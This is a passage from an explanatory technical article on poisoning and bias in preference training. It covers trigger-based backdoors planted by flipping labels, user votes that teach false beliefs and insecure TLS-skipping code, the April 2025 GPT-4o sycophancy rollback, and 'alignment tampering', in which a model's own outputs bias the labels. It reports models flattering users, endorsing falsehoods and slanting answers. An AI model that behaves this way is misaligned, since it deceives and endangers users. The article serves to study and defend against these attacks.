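The second attack, alignment deterioration, flips labels. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, rates each answer separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. Fu and colleagues flipped 5% of its pairs, about 3,100. They chose pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality but far apart on the one trait they wanted to damage, much as RankPoison selects pairs whose answers are nearly equal in safety.

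A larger model was not reliably safer. The table compares attacked models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with clean models of the same size, averaging the results over the four names in the first attack and the four qualities in the second.

| Parameters | Rise in answers with the planted name (percentage points) | Drop in the targeted quality (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 29.2 | 23.3 |
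| 3 billion | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| 14 billion | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| 32 billion | 54.0 | 33.5 |

In the second attack, the damage grew with every increase in size, perhaps partly because a better model has more performance to lose. Results differed in other model families. Content injection raised mentions by 67 points in the 7B version of Llama 2 but by 12 in the 13B version. The two Yi models, from the Chinese company 01.AI, hardly responded. Without the trigger, most models stayed within two points of their clean versions.

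The result for a single model could also vary widely with the details of the attack. In Llama 2 7B, mentions of Trump rose by 96 points, but mentions of Tesla rose by only 4. In Llama 3 8B, one trigger raised mentions of Tesla by 5 points and another raised them by 97. A low attack success rate in one test is therefore poor evidence that a model resists poisoning. The choice of preference algorithm mattered less. On Llama 2 7B, a label-flipping attack caused average damage of 30 points with DPO and 23 to 29 points with four related algorithms, including one designed to tolerate noisy labels.

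Fu and colleagues then varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01% to 5% and found a roughly log-linear relation, in which the logarithm of the effect rises in a straight line with the amount of poison. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, their fitted line is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r-7.41$$

where $r$ is the poisoned share of the dataset and $f$ is the share of answers to triggered prompts that mention Tesla. With no poison, $f$ is 0.06%. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies it by about 4.2, which gives 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 4.5% at 3%.

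The useful finding from Fu and colleagues is that the effect of poison starts small and then climbs steeply. They also conclude that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model, but their formula doesn't support this very well, since 0.1% of poison would raise mentions of Tesla only from 0.06% to 0.07%. The formula also can't hold at all poisoning rates. For Llama 3 8B and Trump, its line passes 100% of answers at a rate of about 2.7%. For the older Qwen1.5 14B, the Tesla line predicts 6% at a rate of 3%, where the main experiment found about 65%.

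Fu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor stays confined to the triggers in the training data. Every prompt stated the current year, and they poisoned the pairs that gave it as 2024 or 2025 but left those with 2022 or 2023 clean. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which never appeared in training. A planted behaviour could therefore appear only after release, although a tester who tried later dates would find it.

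### The fewest flips an attacker needs

If flipping 0.5% of pairs fails in an experiment, a better choice of pairs might still succeed. Two recent papers therefore analyze simplified models mathematically to find the minimum number of flips needed.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) starts from the fact that flipping a label changes the total push by the same amount at every stage of training. The basil example shows this. At the first step, the honest pair pushed one way with strength 0.05 and the flipped pair pushed the other way with 0.05. Later the strengths were 0.012 and 0.088. Both times they add up to 0.1, the value of $\beta$, because $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$.

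In a real language model, the direction of the push still changes as the parameters change. Yang and colleagues avoid this by assuming a log-linear policy, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights. Each flip then contributes a fixed arrow. The attacker has a target policy in mind, and the clean data would pull the weights away from it with some force $g^\dagger$. The attack succeeds if the arrows from the flipped pairs add up to exactly the opposite force. No arrow is longer than $2\beta$, so the number of flips $K$ must satisfy

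$$K\;\geq\;\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

where $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ is the length of $g^\dagger$. This may look as if a low $\beta$ protects the model, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues found that it makes poisoning easier. But the part of $g^\dagger$ that comes from the preference data shrinks along with $\beta$. The rest comes from an extra penalty that Yang and colleagues add to keep the weights near their starting values.

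The attacker may need many more flips than this minimum if the arrows point in different directions. A hundred arrows of equal length reach a hundred times as far as one if they all point the same way, but only ten times as far if they are at right angles to one another. Yang and colleagues turn this into a test that can prove, for a given dataset and target, that no attack with $K$ flips will work. An inconclusive result doesn't prove that an attack exists. Finding the smallest successful set of flips is computationally hard in general. The researchers' methods recovered all seven flips that they had hidden among 50 real preference pairs, but they had built that problem to have a solution.

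In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether an attacker who already has a working set of flips could produce the same reward model with fewer. They assume that the reward model also has fixed features, that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label as well as flip it outright, and that the developer trains on the expected loss. Under these assumptions, two sets of label changes have the same effect whenever they add up to the same total in feature space. A large dataset contains many pairs whose effects overlap, so the attacker can drop the redundant flips.

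The number of flips the method can remove depends on how many pairs there are for each feature. On the same dataset, a reward model with a richer set of features needs at least as many flips. In simulations, Kusaka and colleagues could usually reduce the number once the pairs outnumbered the features by about five to one. They then applied the method to RankPoison's attack on answer length, which had flipped 5% of the labels, and trained three real models with DPO. On Anthropic's 160,800 pairs, the method removed 20% to 30% of the flips, leaving 3.5% to 4% of the dataset altered. It removed 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs and none on one of 3,820 pairs.

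Some of the reduction in flips on Anthropic's data came from weakening the attack. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model gave answers 55% longer than normal after the original attack and 27% longer after the one with fewer flips. DPO normally changes the features along with everything else in the network, so the proofs do not strictly cover these models. When the features change, Kusaka and colleagues can calculate a number of flips below which the attack must fail, but they cannot guarantee that it succeeds above that number.

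Neither paper gives a percentage of flipped pairs that a developer could treat as safe. The minimum number of flips depends on the attacker's target and on how similar the pairs are. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and others of attackers who add new pairs without changing existing ones. It found that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

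### Preferring an answer without giving it

These theories treat the attack as successful once the policy or reward model is close to the attacker's target. An October 2026 experiment shows that a policy can learn nearly all the planted preferences and still rarely act on them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) mainly study SFT data that improves a model's score on a standard test and also plants a backdoor. In an appendix, they try the same idea with DPO.

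Wu and colleagues started from two models that had already gone through SFT: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter research model. They then trained each model with one pass of DPO on Anthropic's preference data, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The trigger was the subject of artificial intelligence, and the planted behaviour was to speak negatively about it when nobody had asked for an opinion. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer was negative about AI and the rejected answer gave similar information without the negativity. These were not existing pairs that had been flipped.

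Before DPO, Pythia gave the planted answer the higher probability in 6.5% of the poisoned training pairs, compared with 98.7% afterwards. For Qwen, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. But on new prompts about AI, Pythia produced the negative behaviour only 30% of the time and Qwen 7%, up from 1% in both cases.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a model answers one prompt a million times. The table gives the expected count of each kind of answer before DPO and in two possible outcomes after it.

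| Answer | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer from the pair | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Rejected answer from the pair | 100 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Other answers that are negative about AI | 9,990 | 299,980 | 69,995 |
| All remaining answers | 989,900 | 699,999 | about 930,000 |

Before training, the rejected answer is ten times as probable as the planted one. In both outcomes, the planted answer ends up twenty times as probable as the rejected one, so the model has learned the preference. The DPO loss on this pair is the same in both outcomes because it depends only on the first two rows. But a user would see a negative answer 30% of the time in outcome A and 7% in outcome B. In outcome B, the planted answer is half as common as it was before training.

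*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states formally that DPO has no direct preference signal for an answer that never appears in the dataset. Training changes the probability of such an answer only because the same parameters produce every answer.

Outcome B, in which both answers in the pair become rarer, is common and is known as likelihood displacement. The loss depends on logarithms, so dividing the rejected answer's probability by a hundred improves the margin as much as multiplying the chosen answer's probability by a hundred. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), both answers often become less probable when they are similar in meaning, as Wu and colleagues' were. The lost probability must move to other answers, and experiments in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirm that these can include answers outside the dataset.

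Displacement can also do harm even when the data isn't poisoned. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes training Llama 3 8B to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. So neither an attacker who plants a preference nor a developer with clean data can be sure which behaviour will become more common.

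Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's focus on relative preference may explain their result. They report which answer in each pair was more probable, but not whether the planted answers became more or less probable overall, so displacement is only one possible explanation. Another is that the models did not fully generalise to new prompts, since only the preference figures come from training pairs. Measuring preferences on new pairs would help distinguish these explanations. Wu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so the difference between Pythia's 30% and Qwen's 7% may be partly due to chance.

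Such data can do harm even at these low rates. If 7% of a popular chatbot's answers about AI were slanted, many people would read them. The poisoned training also raised helpfulness scores by 1 point for Pythia and 18.3 points for Qwen, which would give a developer a reason to keep the data.

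## User ratings that teach a model falsehoods or flattery

The attackers in the experiments so far were raters, data suppliers or maintainers of public datasets. A chatbot's users can also affect preference training, because many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers and the company may train on the votes. Users cannot write the answers or see the rest of the data, but anyone can open an account, and a company knows much less about its users than about its contractors.

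Two cases from 2025 show different ways that training on user ratings can go wrong. In one, researchers at MIT and IBM played a dishonest user who votes for falsehoods. In the other, OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on user votes that were, as far as anyone knows, honest, and had to withdraw it because it flattered people.

### Training on a single vote

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, whereas a thumbs-up applies to only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss for this kind of data. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after two psychologists who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. If upvotes and downvotes have equal weight, the loss is

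$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,f)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,(\log\rho_\theta(y)-z_0)\big)\Big]$$

Each example has a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a vote $f$, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the same as in DPO, and the reference point $z_0$ is the policy's overall drift from its frozen copy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An upvoted answer counts as a gain only if its log-probability has risen by more than this drift.

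Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Votes are cheaper and more plentiful than preference pairs, which makes KTO attractive to a company with many users.

A vote that contradicts what the policy has already learned has less influence in KTO than in DPO. In KTO, each vote pushes the answer's log-probability with strength $\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, where $u=\beta(\log\rho_\theta(y)-z_0)$. With $\beta=0.1$, this strength starts at 0.025 for every vote and falls to about 0.010 once $u$ reaches 2 or −2, whichever way the vote goes. In DPO, a flipped pair gains strength as the policy learns from the honest pairs.

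This gives some protection against stray bad votes on subjects where good votes have already shaped the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that it can also stop a model from learning things that are true but difficult. A false vote on a new subject has its full effect because the policy has not yet learned anything that the vote would contradict.

The general version of the loss lets developers weight upvotes and downvotes differently. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the approved answers and gave each remaining one about 13 times the weight of a disapproved one. The resulting model still beat one trained with DPO on all the data. This weighting helps developers whose users rarely upvote, but a dishonest upvote would get the same extra weight.

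### Voting for an imaginary animal

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Almog Hilel and three colleagues used KTO to test whether a user could plant a false belief in a model using only prompts and votes. Their main example was an imaginary jungle animal called a wag. The simulated user wrote a prompt that made the model about equally likely to give a false answer or a harmless one, then upvoted the answer if it was false and downvoted it if it was harmless.

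Upvoting the false answer has the most effect per attempt when the model gives the two answers about equally often. Suppose they are the only possible answers and the model gives the false one with probability $p$. The user can then upvote it in a share $p$ of attempts. Each upvote raises its log-probability roughly in proportion to $1-p$, because an answer that is already almost certain can't become much more likely. The average increase per attempt is therefore roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half.

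Other people will never type the attacker's strange prompt, so the attack is only useful if its effect spreads to ordinary questions. It can spread because the model uses the same parameters to answer both. When training makes a sentence about wags more probable after the attacker's prompt, it also changes how the model continues other text that mentions wags. The model could in principle learn a narrower rule that applies only to the strange prompt, but if nobody else has voted on answers about wags, the data contains no examples that favor that rule.

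Hilel and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from UltraFeedback. For comparison, they simulated an attacker who had direct access to the data and could also write the answers. They then gave the model questions with two possible answers and counted how often it assigned the false one a higher probability.

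| What the attacker controlled | False answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before the attack) | 5% |
| Prompts and votes | 51% |
| Prompts and votes, with the ordinary question added to each prompt | 65% |
| The training data itself | 97% |

One passage gives the starting figure as 0.05%, which is presumably the fraction 0.05. Adding the ordinary question probably helped by making the training prompts more like those the model would see later. Writing the answers directly was still much more effective, so the user's limited control provides some protection.

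Zephyr's score on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a standard multiple-choice general knowledge test, hardly changed. It was 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the attack with direct access, and it stayed around 60% in the other runs. A developer who checked only this kind of score would not have noticed the attack.

### False news and insecure code

Next, Hilel and colleagues tried false headlines about real subjects, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 and an emergency interest rate rise by the Federal Reserve. They varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary data and ran each combination 240 times, 60 for each of four headlines.

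Adding 1,000 poisoned examples to 2,000 ordinary ones raised the preference for the false headline from about 27% to 85%. Adding the same 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary examples raised it from 32% to 73%. The final preference was only 12 percentage points lower, even though the poisoned share of the dataset had fallen from a third to 9%. The latest version of the paper reports a multiple-choice result of 80.7% for false news.

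The poisoning rate can therefore be a poor guide to this kind of attack. The ordinary examples did not contradict the headlines, and Zephyr had little left to learn from them because its developers had already trained it on UltraFeedback. Fresh votes from users who knew the true interest rate would probably have been a better defence. The experiments also do not show what 1,000 poisoned examples would do among millions of real votes, which is closer to what a large company might have.

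In a third test, the attacker wanted the model to write code that skips the usual check that a website is genuine before sending it private data. Without this check, someone on the same network could impersonate the site and read the data. Hilel and colleagues used 5,000 examples, 2,000 of them poisoned. The model preferred the insecure code on 53% of multiple-choice questions, up from 3% or less.

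The first version of the paper concludes that a few hundred examples are enough to change a model's coding habits, but the coding experiment used 2,000, or 40% of the data. The figure of a few hundred better fits the experiment with the invented animal, which used 200 poisoned examples. OpenAI also capped prompts at 200 per user for InstructGPT. A similar cap on votes would stop one account from supplying 1,000 or 2,000 examples, though an attacker could open more accounts.

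An attacker may not need the vote button if the company trains on its users' prompts. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, studied users who supply only prompts, while a reward model scores the answers. One of their methods was to find prompts that produce toxic answers with unexpectedly high scores. When these prompts made up 1% of the data, the trained model's answers to prompts containing a trigger word were up to twice as toxic.

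### Preferring a falsehood and writing it

The results look much less alarming when the model has to write its own answers. The first version of *LLM Hypnosis* used only multiple-choice tests, but the latest adds open questions, with GPT-4o judging the answers. For invented facts and false news, the share of poisoned answers reached 16% only when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, and few attackers could supply half of a company's feedback.

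Wu and colleagues' DPO models showed a similar gap between learning a preference and acting on it. A model can favor one of the two sentences compared in a multiple-choice test, yet write something different from both when asked an open question.

The judge gave each answer one score for repeating the planted claim and another for subtler influence, such as an unexplained negative tone. The first counted for 70% of the total and the second for 30%. An answer needed a total of 0.4 out of 1 to count as poisoned, so subtle influence alone could never be enough. The 16% figure may therefore leave out some answers that the attack affected.

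Hilel and colleagues also trained the models for the open questions differently, using smaller steps and three passes over the data to keep them from collapsing. This suggests that the original settings could produce a model that scored well on multiple choice but wrote badly. TinyMMLU might not reveal this, since it is also multiple choice. The two sets of figures therefore differ in how the models were trained as well as in the form of the question.

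The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of free-text answers, slightly more than the 53% in the multiple-choice test. The attack may carry over better for code because the model can write nearly the same program as before and change one setting. To spread false news, it has to bring up a claim it would not otherwise have mentioned. Insecure code is also more worrying in practice, because people often run code without reading every line.

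These small experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model and one type of security flaw. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already filter out such feedback, and they told the major providers about the attack.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

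In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI says the model became sycophantic because the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an ordinary part of how OpenAI trains its models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, says the April update added a new reward signal based on these votes. Both accounts can be true if earlier versions used the votes in some other way.

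OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The company believes that the changes in this update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how adding a signal could do this. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he gives his basil a full glass of water every day and asks what it thinks. One answer warns him that the plant will probably drown, and another praises his dedication. The main signal scores the warning 1 point higher, while the signal from user votes scores the praise 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the votes have 20%, the warning's combined score is 0.4 points higher. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the praise's is 0.2 points higher, and reinforcement learning makes such praise more common,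 even though each signal still gives the same scores.

OpenAI did not publish the real weights or an experiment that removed the new signal. It called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. User votes are the most likely cause, but OpenAI has not shown how much of the flattery they caused.

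### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, in which a model answers prepared sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for model behaviour discourage it and its researchers had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and their reactions were compared with other users' reactions. The small group seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence, because the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback used in training. If people upvote flattery, their votes will push the model towards flattery and then make the flattering model look like an improvement.

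Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned with its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

According to a November 2025 summary of a *New York Times* investigation by The Decoder, a technology news site, a version known internally as HH won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it to improve engagement. This contradicts OpenAI's statement that testers had not explicitly raised the problem. On either account, the human testers noticed something that the measurements did not show.

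OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This was quicker than replacing the model and reduced some of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

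The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. The Decoder reports that the restored March version also had problems. OpenAI's leaders had received puzzling emails that March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated copy of the *Times* investigation. So the vote-based signal in the April update probably made an existing tendency worse.

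### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to add tests for sycophancy before each release. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It planned to offer an optional trial for volunteers, pay more attention to hands-on testing and publish the known limitations of each update.

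Most of these measures concern the decision to release a model. They make it more likely that someone will catch a flattering model, but they don't stop users from voting for flattery. The plan to weight long-term satisfaction addresses this, although OpenAI did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

The commercial pressure also remained. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company had also brought back a warmer tone because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. This does not mean that OpenAI was still training on votes in the same way. Cox's reporting on Project Lily showed that by September 2026 it also had contractors rating real ChatGPT conversations, which adds the opinion of someone other than the person being flattered.

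### When averaging over users helps

It may seem that a company with millions of users need not worry about a few bad votes. For KTO, a short calculation shows when this is true. Suppose many people vote on the same answer and a share $q$ of them upvote it. With equal weights, the average loss is

$$q\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)+(1-q)\,\sigma(u)=q-(2q-1)\,\sigma(u)$$

If $q$ is more than one half, the loss falls as $u$ rises, so training keeps making the answer more probable. If $q$ is less than one half, training keeps making it less probable. A reward model would settle at a gap that reflects how divided the voters were. Here, training keeps moving toward the majority's preference however narrow the majority is, although the gradient shrinks over time.

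If 1,000 honest people vote on a false answer and 700 of them downvote it, an attacker needs more than 400 extra upvotes to outweigh them. If nobody else has voted on the subject, one upvote is enough to tip the ratings toward the falsehood, though a noticeable effect on the model may take many more. This is why an invented animal is an easy target. A small company or an obscure medicine might be nearly as easy to target, and a falsehood about either could do real harm.

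Attacks can also work on subjects that many people discuss. In Hilel and colleagues' experiment, a false headline about Apple worked because the ordinary data contained no votes against that claim. To prevent this, the company training the model needs honest votes on the particular falsehood or something close to it.

DPO follows the majority less reliably than KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO's optimal policy can still produce the minority's preferred answer more often than the majority's if the starting model was much more likely to give that answer. When 60% of voters prefer one answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, this happens if the starting model was more than about 58 times as likely to give the other one. However, they also see a drawback in KTO's tendency to follow the majority, because it can override the preferences of smaller groups.

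The majority of voters may also differ from the majority of users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real conversation in which someone used a jailbreak to get a harmful answer from a model and then praised it. This person may not have cared how the model was trained, but training on the praise would have the same effect as training on a malicious vote. Most people never send such prompts, so most votes on the answers will come from those who do.

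Averaging does not correct a bias that most voters share. Suppose each person has a 55% chance of preferring the flattering answer. The chance that the majority will favour flattery is about 82% with 100 voters, and it is almost certain with 10,000. Adding votes cancels out random errors but not the shared preference for flattery.

There is some evidence of such a preference outside OpenAI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort people's beliefs or take over their moral judgements and personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which involved distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs of any of the three problems received more thumbs-up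 than average.

This is a correlation, and people who vote may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that some users may want to defer to the model. Still, the problem seems to carry over into training. On artificial test prompts, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more troubling answer.

Asking people again later might correct some of this, and OpenAI's plan to measure long-term satisfaction seems to require it. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it at once. They also found about 50 cases in which people came to believe elaborate falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, and acted on them. Most showed no regret because they still believed the falsehoods, so a later survey would probably record them as satisfied.

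## A model whose own outputs bias the preference data

Raters and users often judge answers that come from the model in training, so a fault in those answers can bias the preference data even when every rater is honest. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) named and tested this problem in *Alignment Tampering*. The model can cause this bias without having a goal or being aware that it is in training, although the word "tampering" suggests intent.

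Suppose a model mentions one company's fertiliser whenever it gives good advice about basil, and never when the advice is bad. Raters choose the good advice because it will keep the plant alive. The labels record which answer won but not why, so a reward model trained on them may learn to favour mentions of the fertiliser as well as good advice. Training then makes the model mention the fertiliser more often, although no rater wanted that. ChatGPT's flattery was different, since users seem to have liked the flattery itself.

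### Building the test model

Hahm and colleagues wanted a bias that was harmless and easy to count, so they chose mentions of the word "AI" in answers to unrelated questions. They took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and had a small OpenAI model write two kinds of answer. The biased answers were accurate and safe, and used "AI" in almost every sentence. The unbiased answers left the word out and were deliberately unhelpful and harmful.

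They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on these answers in two rounds of SFT. The first round taught it to give biased answers when the prompt contained the trigger phrase "can you" and unbiased answers otherwise. The second round used only prompts with the trigger, half with biased answers and half with unbiased ones. In tests, the model used the keyword in 42.4% of answers to prompts with the trigger and 11.8% of answers to other prompts.

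An attacker could make the model's own outputs bias the preference data by altering the SFT data or supplying the starting model. The attacker would then not need to change any preference labels.

### From honest labels to a biased policy

For the preference data, the model answered 5,120 prompts four times each. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it was not favoring the keyword itself. Hahm and colleagues also paid 20 people to pick the best and worst answers to 50 prompts each.

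| Which answer had the keyword | GPT-4.1's pairs | Human judges' pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen answer | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only the rejected answer | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When only one answer in a pair had the keyword, that answer won 99.7% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 96.5% with the human judges. GPT-4.1 and the judges ranked the same answer first for only 54% of prompts, but both sets of labels had nearly the same bias.

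Only about 20% of the prompts in Anthropic's data contain the trigger, so at least half of the pairs in the table's first row must come from prompts without it. The model used the keyword in 11.8% of its answers to prompts without the trigger, but with four attempts per prompt, the chance of at least one biased answer is about 39%. That answer will usually be the best of the four.

The reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the keyword itself. Given two answers with similar content, it scored the one with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time. Hahm and colleagues then trained the policy with PPO and, separately, with DPO. Both methods raised the bias rate, the share of answers to 500 test prompts that contained the keyword, from 0.194 to 1.00. The model now used the keyword with or without the trigger, so this was no longer a backdoor. Its answers also won more often against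 those of the original model, which a developer would take as a sign that training was going well.

The weak drift penalty probably helped PPO go this far. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a reward advantage of $d$ multiplies one answer's probability relative to another's by $e^{d/\beta}$. Hahm and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, so an advantage of only 0.01 points would multiply the relative probability by about 22,000.

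### The best-of-N calculation

A developer can also use a reward model without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes $N$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a share $q$ of the answers is biased, and biased answers always score higher than unbiased ones. The selected answer is then unbiased only if all $N$ answers are, so

$$P(\text{selected answer is biased})=1-(1-q)^N$$

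Hahm and colleagues ran this test on a second model, trained without a trigger. It gave biased answers 45.4% of the time on all kinds of prompts. The table compares the formula with their results. The third column shows an invented case in which half the prompts have $q=0.22$ and half have $q=0.69$.

| $N$ | Formula with $q=0.454$ | Two kinds of prompt | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.5% | 45.4% |
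| 2 | 70.2% | 64.8% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.2% |

The observed rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably for two reasons. One is that biased answers sometimes lose to unbiased ones. If $q$ were 0.454 for every prompt, a biased answer would have to beat an unbiased one about 90% of the time to produce the observed 65.0% at $N=2$.

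The other reason is that $q$ varies from prompt to prompt. Extra samples make little difference on a prompt where most answers are already biased, and they often fail to turn up a biased answer on a prompt where such answers are rare. The average over all prompts is therefore lower than the formula gives for the average $q$. The invented case fits the results up to $N=8$ even though biased answers never lose in it. Both reasons probably contribute, but we can't tell from these figures alone how much each does.

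Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that covers both. For a single prompt, best-of-N sampling changes the share of biased answers by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(b,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $b$ is 1 for a biased answer and 0 for an unbiased one, and $U$ is the share of the model's possible answers to that prompt that score no higher than this one. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, measures how closely the two quantities rise and fall together. If biased answers always score higher, the formula reduces to $1-(1-q)^N-q$, which is the simple result minus the starting share. If the scores overlap, the change is smaller. If the model always or never shows the bias on a prompt, $b$ doesn't vary and the change is zero.

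Variation between prompts matters even more for the model with the trigger. Its initial bias rate was 0.20. The simple formula predicts that this would rise to 0.97 at $N=16$, but the observed rate was 0.60. Best-of-16 sampling can make a kind of answer at most sixteen times as common as before, so it has little effect on prompts where the keyword almost never appears. PPO has no such limit, because each round of training starts from a policy that the previous round has already shifted.

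### What the effect depends on

To test whether the link between keyword and quality was responsible, Hahm and colleagues trained two more models. The first model's biased and unbiased answers were about equally good. Its biased answers were then slightly less likely to be chosen than rejected, and best-of-N sampling did not make them more common. The second model had what they call a weak link, meaning its biased answers were only a little better than its unbiased ones. Its bias rate still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as $N$ went from 1 to 16. A preference label doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was, so a small but consistent advantage in quality is enough to amplify the bias.

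They also replaced the biased reward model with four public ones that had never seen the tampered data. When two answers had similar content, all four usually scored the one without the keyword higher. But the bias rate still rose with $N$, because the tampered model's biased answers were better than its unbiased ones. Skywork-Reward, one of the four, gave the biased answers an average score of −6.3, compared with −37.4 for the unbiased ones. Even a perfect judge of helpfulness and safety would have made the keyword more common here, so checking the reward model for bias cannot rule out the problem.

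Hahm and colleagues also ran the reverse test, giving biased preference data to clean models. They fine-tuned two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on ordinary conversations and confirmed that better answers from these models were no more likely to contain the keyword. They then trained both models with PPO, using reward models built from the tampered pairs. When each model's answers were at their best, the bias rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. Llama's increase is about 20 answers if the test again used 500 prompts, so it could be partly chance. Biased data can evidently pass the bias to another model, but the effect is much weaker when that model can write good answers without the keyword.

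A small amount of tampered data may be enough to raise the bias rate. When Hahm and colleagues mixed tampered pairs into Anthropic's original data, a share of 3% did not raise the bias rate under best-of-N sampling, but 5% raised it about as much as the fully tampered dataset did. Label-flipping attacks on randomly chosen pairs needed a similar share, 4% to 5%, against PPO and DPO.

The effect also appeared with three other public prompt collections. Hahm and colleagues say this happened because the trigger occurs naturally in all of them, but that can't be the main reason. In UltraFeedback, only 4% of prompts contain the trigger, yet in 30% of the resulting pairs only the chosen answer was biased. Most of those pairs must come from prompts without the trigger, where the model used the keyword anyway.

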